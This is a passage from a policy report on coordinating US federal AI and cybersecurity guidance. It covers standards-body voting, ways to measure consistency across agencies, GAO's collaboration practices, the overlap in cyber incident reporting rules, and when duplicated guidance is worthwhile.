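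Preparation for the next ballot should include a plan for what to do if the United States loses. A new project generally needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and an offer of experts from at least five, so one country cannot stop it. At least three of the four projects the United States objected to in October 2024 went ahead. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed the subjects of two of them, the description of machine-learning models and the quality of generative AI's output, among its new areas of work in 2025. By March 2026, NIST was contributing to the third, on assessing reliability. Joining that project after objecting to it was probably sensible, since experts inside a project can still correct its errors.

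At later stages, a vote against a draft standard counts only if it comes with technical reasons. An agency that wants a negative vote should therefore supply those reasons, and preferably wording it would accept, well before the advisory group meets.

### Coordination and private leadership

Some in industry could fairly object that this preparation gives the government too much influence. The two interagency working groups have only federal members. If agencies agree on a position there and then present it jointly to the advisory group, companies may find it hard to oppose, especially those that need FDA approval or a defence contract. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, told NIST that industry should continue to lead standards development, with support from government and civil society. Foreign governments that control their own delegations could also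 cite a joint federal position as a precedent.

In its advice on the Action Plan, ANSI (2025) defended the private-led standards system together with the public-private partnerships that contribute to it. *Calls for national standards grow as US AI Action Plan takes shape*, published by Biometric Update, quotes a request for the government to prioritise private-led work "that involve[s] the participation of all affected stakeholders, including government". ANSI (2024) had already called NIST's engagement plan an "essential tool" for coordination between the public and private sectors. ANSI's role depends on the private-led system, so its support for that system is unsurprising, but its support for active government involvement is better evidence that the two can coexist.

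There is less evidence about the harm caused by failing to coordinate. The agencies in NIST's survey reported too few staff and too little participation, but no public clashes with one another. If an FDA employee and an NSA employee did give opposite advice on the incident schema, other delegations could quote whichever suited them, and the committee might adopt wording that neither agency could use. A poor definition could stay in contracts and software for years, because ISO normally reviews a standard after five years. Its main standard on AI terms, published in 2022, is due for review in 2027.

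The objection is strongest when agencies try to agree on everything, and much weaker if they agree only on the circular's "matters of paramount importance" and let their experts speak freely on the rest. Agencies can also raise their concerns with the advisory group while they are still reconciling their comments, so that companies can respond before the agencies settle on a position. Agencies have only about five of the 40 members, so they cannot impose a position anyway. At the ITU, where governments are the members, companies have more reason to worry about agencies preparing in private, and they should have a chance to give State their views first.

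NIST's Zero Drafts project offers a more open way to prepare. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and takes comments at each stage before submitting the text to a standards body. In March 2026, NIST was applying the method to two of its four original topics, with advice from its AI consortium, outside listening sessions and the interagency group. Companies and agencies can comment on the same text, and disagreements emerge before anyone has to defend a national position. The method takes too much work to use for every project, and a standards body can still rewrite the result, but it would suit a subject such as incident reporting, which affects several agencies and many companies.

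For most other projects, the risk that federal agencies will be absent is probably greater than the risk that they will dominate. An agency with one AI specialist may have to choose between attending a week of meetings and finishing its own guidance. Sharing delegates would help. For example, NIST could present the FDA's comments in one working group while the FDA presented NIST's in another. Each agency would need to trust the other to report any lost arguments promptly and accurately.

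## Checking whether coordination works and what it costs

Sharing delegates, comparing drafts and maintaining crosswalks all take time that staff could spend writing guidance or helping a hospital under attack. Five measures would be more useful for judging whether that time was well spent than counts of meetings, signatures or published documents, because agencies could meet every week and still publish the imagined 180-day and 30-day rules side by side. No federal body appears to publish any of the five for AI guidance, so the figures in the examples are invented.

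### Five measures

#### Unresolved conflicts

The coordinator keeps a log of conflicts. Each entry records the two recommendations, the agencies that issued them, the readers affected, and the dates the conflict was found and resolved. The coordinator then reports how many entries are open, how old the oldest is, and how many pairs of recommendations staff compared.

The number of pairs checked matters because people who check more pairs find more conflicts. Six conflicts in 300 pairs is a lower rate than one conflict in 30 pairs. Checking the same topics, such as log retention and agent identity, every year makes the results easier to compare.

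Agencies can also clear entries from the log by writing vague guidance. "Keep prompts for an appropriate period" conflicts with nothing, but the hospital still wouldn't know how long to keep them. Before closing an entry, the coordinator should ask two readers to apply the new text separately and check whether they arrive at the same rule.

#### Repetition without a cross-reference

For each new document, a mapper counts the recommendations that another agency's earlier document fully covers but that do not cite it. The uncredited share is this count divided by the total number of recommendations in the new document. In the earlier worked example, agency A's advice fully covered 8 of agency B's 15 recommendations. If agency B had cited agency A for six of those eight, the uncredited share would be 2 out of 15, or 13 per cent.

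The measure allows repetition with a reference because a banker may read only the banking document, and a reader who knows both texts can skip the repeated parts. Only references placed beside the recommendation should count, because otherwise an agency could reduce its score to zero with a list of links on the last page. The score also depends on how the mapper splits recommendations that combine several actions, so the same person should split them each year, or each mapper should follow the same written rule.

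#### Time from draft to release

Coordination time runs from when the lead agency first sends a complete draft to another agency until the final version comes out. Unfinished documents have to be included, because leaving them out understates the delay. Suppose three documents took 6, 8 and 10 months, and two others are still unfinished after 20 and 24. The median for the finished documents is 8 months, but the median for all five is 10. Counting only finished documents would also leave out NIST's AI overlays, which missed their June target for full drafts.

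A short time can also mean that the lead agency consulted nobody, or waited to share the draft until it was nearly final. Counting the substantive changes made in response to other agencies' comments helps distinguish a quick review from a token one.

#### Age of crosswalks

The share of crosswalks for which neither document has changed since the last check is a better measure than the crosswalks' average age, meaning the time since someone last compared each one with both documents. Age can mislead because a crosswalk may stay accurate for three years if neither document changes, but may be wrong within a month if NIST revises one of them. Staff can raise the share by resetting the date of the last check without rereading anything, so a second person should recheck a few rows.

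#### Hours that readers spend

The most important measure, and the hardest to take, is how long people need to reach a decision using federal advice. An agency could ask a dozen people from hospitals, utilities and small manufacturers to use that advice to write a rule on how long to keep an AI agent's prompts. An observer would time how long they take to find the documents, compare them and decide. After the agencies revise their texts, a new group with similar experience would do the same task, because the first group would already know the answer.

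Volunteers probably come from organisations with staff to spare, so the results may understate the burden on a rural hospital. Someone who gives up after 20 minutes, or accepts a chatbot's answer that overlooks the conflict, will look efficient, so the agency has to judge the rules people write as well as the time they take. Agencies already estimate how many hours their forms take under the Paperwork Reduction Act, but those estimates generally exclude time spent only reading advice.

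Reader hours can also be roughly compared with agency staff hours. Suppose a joint document takes six agencies 900 staff hours, compared with 400 if one agency writes it and the others comment. The joint text offsets the extra 500 hours if it saves 250 readers two hours each. Advice for every American hospital could easily save that much time. Advice for the few companies that train the most capable models could not, though preventing one serious error might justify the extra work.

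### GAO's eight practices applied to AI

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies. Comparing coordination with them can help explain why it is going well or badly, which measures of results do not. GAO checked an earlier list of practices against academic literature and interviews with nine specialists and six award-winning senior officials, then illustrated it with cases from its own audits. The practices are well-informed judgements, but individual cases cannot show how much each one contributes to success.

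The marks below show how well federal AI guidance followed GAO's practices as of early December 2026. GAO did not assign them. "Unknown" means agencies may be following the practice without publishing the evidence.

| Practice | Mark | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Partly met | Executive Order 14409 sets tasks and deadlines, but no shared goal of consistent advice |
| Ensure accountability | Unknown | No apparent public measure of consistency; no public sign of whether managers answer for it |
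| Bridge organisational cultures | Partly met | NIST, NSA and CISA agreed on "control incident", but sector documents define AI differently |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Partly met | The Super Intelligence Force has a chair, but the order's three joint leads cannot break a tie |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Partly met | The order assigns tasks, but nobody has a clear duty to settle conflicts in advice to companies |
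| Include relevant participants | Partly met | The TRAINS taskforce is broad, but the Force's leaders include nobody from CISA, Commerce or Treasury |
| Leverage resources and information | Partly met | Agencies share testing expertise, but the order relies on existing budgets |
| Develop and update written agreements | Partly met | Standards working groups have public charters, but no known public agreement divides guidance topics |

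The last practice would take the least work, since a short public agreement on who writes about what could be enough. Accountability needs more thought. In one of GAO's examples, the Department of Agriculture was taking over a biological research facility and made a successful transfer part of the performance standards for the leaders and staff involved. An agency could similarly judge the manager of an AI document partly on whether staff found and resolved conflicts before release.

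In another of GAO's cases, sites that clean up nuclear waste for the Department of Energy interpreted "research and development" differently, so the office in charge could not be sure it was collecting consistent information. The differing federal definitions of an AI incident could cause the same problem.

Agencies could earn "met" marks on all eight practices and still give poor advice. A group can also succeed without meeting them all. The Joint Task Force of 2009, for example, had no written charter but finished its catalogue in four months. The practices are most useful for finding what to fix after the conflict log or the reader study reveals a problem.

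### What GAO has counted so far

In September 2025 GAO reported that, as of July, 94 federal AI requirements applied across the government or affected all of it. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB documents. OMB was responsible for 15 of them and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for nine. Many concern the government's own use of AI, such as the duty to publish a yearly inventory of uses. The requirements are instructions to agencies, so their number is a poor measure of how much published advice overlaps.

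GAO also listed ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on AI. Some sound alike, such as a select committee and a working group that both coordinate AI research but operate at different levels. Another, a subcommittee on machine learning, exists to carry out the select committee's work. In GAO's descriptions, none of the ten is responsible for reconciling agencies' published advice on safety and security. The list also omits the interagency group on AI standards and the TRAINS taskforce, and it predates the Super Intelligence Force.

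The same report gives reason to worry about accountability. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them. Officials at OMB and the science office declined to meet with GAO for the 2025 review, although the science office sent written comments.

GAO's assessment of AI and cybersecurity, published on 20 November 2026, adds little on who should do what. In its summary, GAO addresses its 16 options to "policymakers", which includes legislatures, agencies, standards organisations and industry, and assigns none to a named agency. One option is more research on managing the identities of AI agents, which NIST's cybersecurity centre is already working on. Another is to harmonise cybersecurity requirements, but several bodies could each assume that another is responsible for this.

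GAO also reports, on its page for the assessment, that defenders have too little data and guidance on using AI security tools. Guidance can be both fragmented and insufficient. A hospital might find four federal documents on logging and none that helps it choose a tool, so simply reducing the number of documents would be a poor goal.

### Cyber incident reporting as a comparison

#### The 2023 count and the proposed remedies

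Federal rules on reporting cyberattacks have had much more scrutiny than AI guidance. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) created a council to reconcile the existing rules and required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a new one. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a report based on the council's work in September 2023. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2023) write in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* that leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed.

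At that time, 22 agencies administered 45 reporting requirements, which the council's chair called "too much of a patchwork" in Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). The law firm Wiley's alert *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) gives a total of 52, including proposed requirements.

The rules differ in what counts as an incident, what starts the reporting deadline, what the report must contain and how to send it. For example, a bank must tell its federal supervisor about a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. If its shares trade publicly, it must also tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. CISA's rule would also require the bank to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has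 occurred.

DHS's eight recommendations included a standard definition of a reportable incident and a common form, as Federal News Network reported, along with model deadlines and triggers. According to TechTarget, agencies could adapt the definition to their sectors and were to adopt it "wherever practicable". That wording gives each regulator a lot of discretion.

#### What has happened since

Progress has been slow. By May 2026 DHS had not reported what became of its eight recommendations, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). A voluntary forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 had called for a harmonisation plan within a year, but the new administration paused that work while it reviewed the memorandum. The National Cyber Director's office, which is legally responsible for coordinating the effort, did not answer GAO's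 requests for information in September 2025 and June 2026.

CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. A lapse in government funding then forced it to cancel meetings with industry planned for March and April 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final version went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November.

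The rule may still reduce duplication. CISA has said it wants to explore letting financial firms satisfy two sets of rules with one report. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. But outsiders could not check this when the rule went for review because, as Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes, the text was not public.

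Meanwhile, forthcoming rules will require federal contractors that hold sensitive information to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026). CISA also introduced a more detailed form for its own incident reports on 9 November, but Mascellino notes that it did not say in its announcement whether companies would use the form under the new rule.

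#### Reading the newer count

In July 2026 GAO counted 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private organisations, issued by 37 agencies. Of these, 48 from 27 agencies require incident reports. In 2023 DHS counted 45 requirements from 22 agencies, but it counted reporting requirements, whereas GAO mostly counted parts of the Code of Federal Regulations, so the higher numbers may not mean that the problem has grown. GAO also warns that its sorting involved judgement and that others might not reproduce its results exactly.

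GAO calls regulations "potentially duplicative" if they require the same type of report. This method has the same weakness as a crosswalk that matches recommendations by subject. Fifteen of the 48 incident-reporting regulations apply to financial services, but a credit union and a stock exchange are regulated by different agencies, so the total overstates what any one firm has to file. Neither the 2023 count nor GAO's measures how many hours firms spend on reporting.

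The evidence on the reporting burden comes mostly from panels. Participants told GAO that duplicate reporting takes time away from responding to a cyberattack. Representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors made similar complaints in a later GAO report, covered by Geller (2026) in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*. Regulated companies have an interest in fewer rules, but their complaint is plausible because several deadlines fall in the first days after an attack, when the few people who handle the reporting are also trying to restore the computers.

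### Where the comparison fails

Reporting rules are compulsory, so a bank has to obey every one that covers it, but federal guidance on chatbots is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore a second document. GAO reported in March 2026 that participants in its panel described harm from overlapping regulations but found CISA's free guidance, tools and risk assessments helpful. Organizations may therefore welcome more voluntary material even where they would not welcome another compulsory report. The difference shrinks when a contract or an examiner holds them to the voluntary advice.

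Regulations are also much easier to count than AI guidance. GAO searched one public code for ten words and phrases, such as "cybersecurity compliance". AI guidance has no equivalent code, and much of it is on agency web pages under two official vocabularies, so any count of overlapping federal AI documents would depend mostly on the search method.

Correcting guidance should be quicker than making a rule. CISA had to propose its rule, take comments and wait for White House review, whereas an agency can sometimes revise a recommendation in weeks. The three years of slow progress on incident reporting therefore probably overstate how hard it would be to reconcile AI guidance. But AI guidance lacks the council, legal deadline and official in charge that incident reporting had, so agencies may never start reconciling it.

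Repetition can also be more useful in risk assessment than in paperwork. Two teams that independently list the dangers of an AI system may each notice something the other missed, whereas filing the same facts on two forms seldom teaches anyone anything new.

### The case for some duplication

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government, which administrators tended to treat as waste. He borrowed from engineering the idea that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if a second part still works when the first fails. The benefit depends on the parts failing independently.

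Suppose each of two drafters overlooks a given hazard 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so a second document cuts the risk of omission by four-fifths.

Shared sources reduce this benefit. Suppose both drafters use the same catalogue of threats, which has a 10 per cent chance of omitting the hazard, and neither notices the omission. When the catalogue includes the hazard, each drafter independently overlooks it one time in nine. Each drafter's chance of missing the hazard is still 0.10 + (0.90 × 1/9), or 20 per cent, but the chance that both miss it is now 0.10 + (0.90 × 1/81), or about 11 per cent.

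| Number of drafters | All miss the hazard, if independent | All miss it, with a shared catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |

If drafters share a catalogue, adding more drafters cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. Federal AI documents share many sources, including NIST's publications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Shared assumptions have the same effect, for example if every drafter pictures an office and none thinks of a power station.

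A second document, even an independent one, helps only the people who read it. If half the readers stop after the first, the average chance of missing the hazard is 12 per cent instead of 4. Duplication also makes unnecessary advice more likely. If each document has a 10 per cent chance of containing a recommendation the reader doesn't need, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one does.

Suppose the second document takes three hours to read and the reader's time is worth $80 an hour, for a total cost of $240. If the drafters worked independently, reading it lowers the chance of missing the hazard by 16 percentage points, so it is worth reading if missing the hazard would cost the reader more than $1,500 on average ($240 ÷ 0.16). If the drafters used the shared catalogue, the reduction is only about 9 points and the threshold rises to $2,700. A hospital worried about fatal medication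 errors should therefore read both documents, while an office that uses AI to summarise meetings should probably read only one.

Agencies can keep most of the benefit of working separately without making readers reconcile different documents. Two teams would list hazards separately, preferably from different sources, and compare their lists only when both are finished, because a team that sees the other's list first will tend to accept its omissions. The agencies would then publish one document, or two with matching text and references. This method takes more work than having one drafter, so it is best kept for subjects where a missed hazard could do serious harm.

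Landau's argument does not support contradictory instructions. Two separate warnings about hidden commands in documents may protect a hospital better than one, but the conflicting 180-day and 30-day rules do not make its record-keeping safer.

A second agency that knows the subject can also serve as a backup if the first changes course or loses its specialists. An agency that relied entirely on someone else's text would have to start again if that text disappeared. The presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure, for example, was no longer on the White House website by June 2026.

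### Staff losses as a limit

Independent drafting, crosswalks and reader studies all need experienced people, and CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce. Suppose a team of 12 spends a tenth of its time reviewing other agencies' drafts, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people. If the team shrinks to eight, the same reviewing takes 15 per cent of its time. The remaining staff also have to cover their former colleagues' work, and reviewing another agency's draft is easy to postpone.

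CISA has begun to recover. In September, it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026), and Nextgov describes a yearlong review of its services as it rebuilds. New employees will need time to learn whom to call at NIST or the NSA and whose informal promises still hold.

The evidence about NIST is less direct. CSC 2.0 (2025), a project continuing the work of a congressional cybersecurity commission, reported cuts to science programmes and a lack of stable leadership at CISA and at Commerce, NIST's parent department. It also found that nearly a quarter of the commission's fully implemented recommendations had lost that status, which it called unprecedented. NIST made its timetable for the AI overlays depend on resources, so a staff shortage may help explain the delay, but the public record does not establish this.

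Shortages of specialists can also make coordination look better than it is. If an agency without specialists copies NIST's text, a conflict log may show fewer conflicts, but the agency has not done the independent check that might have caught NIST's omissions.

An agency with only one or two people assigned to this work should probably start with the conflict log and look first at subjects where a mistake could injure someone or expose many people's records. It can add cross-references while drafting, with little extra work. A university could do the study of readers' hours, or GAO could, since it already convenes industry panels and would not be evaluating its own guidance.
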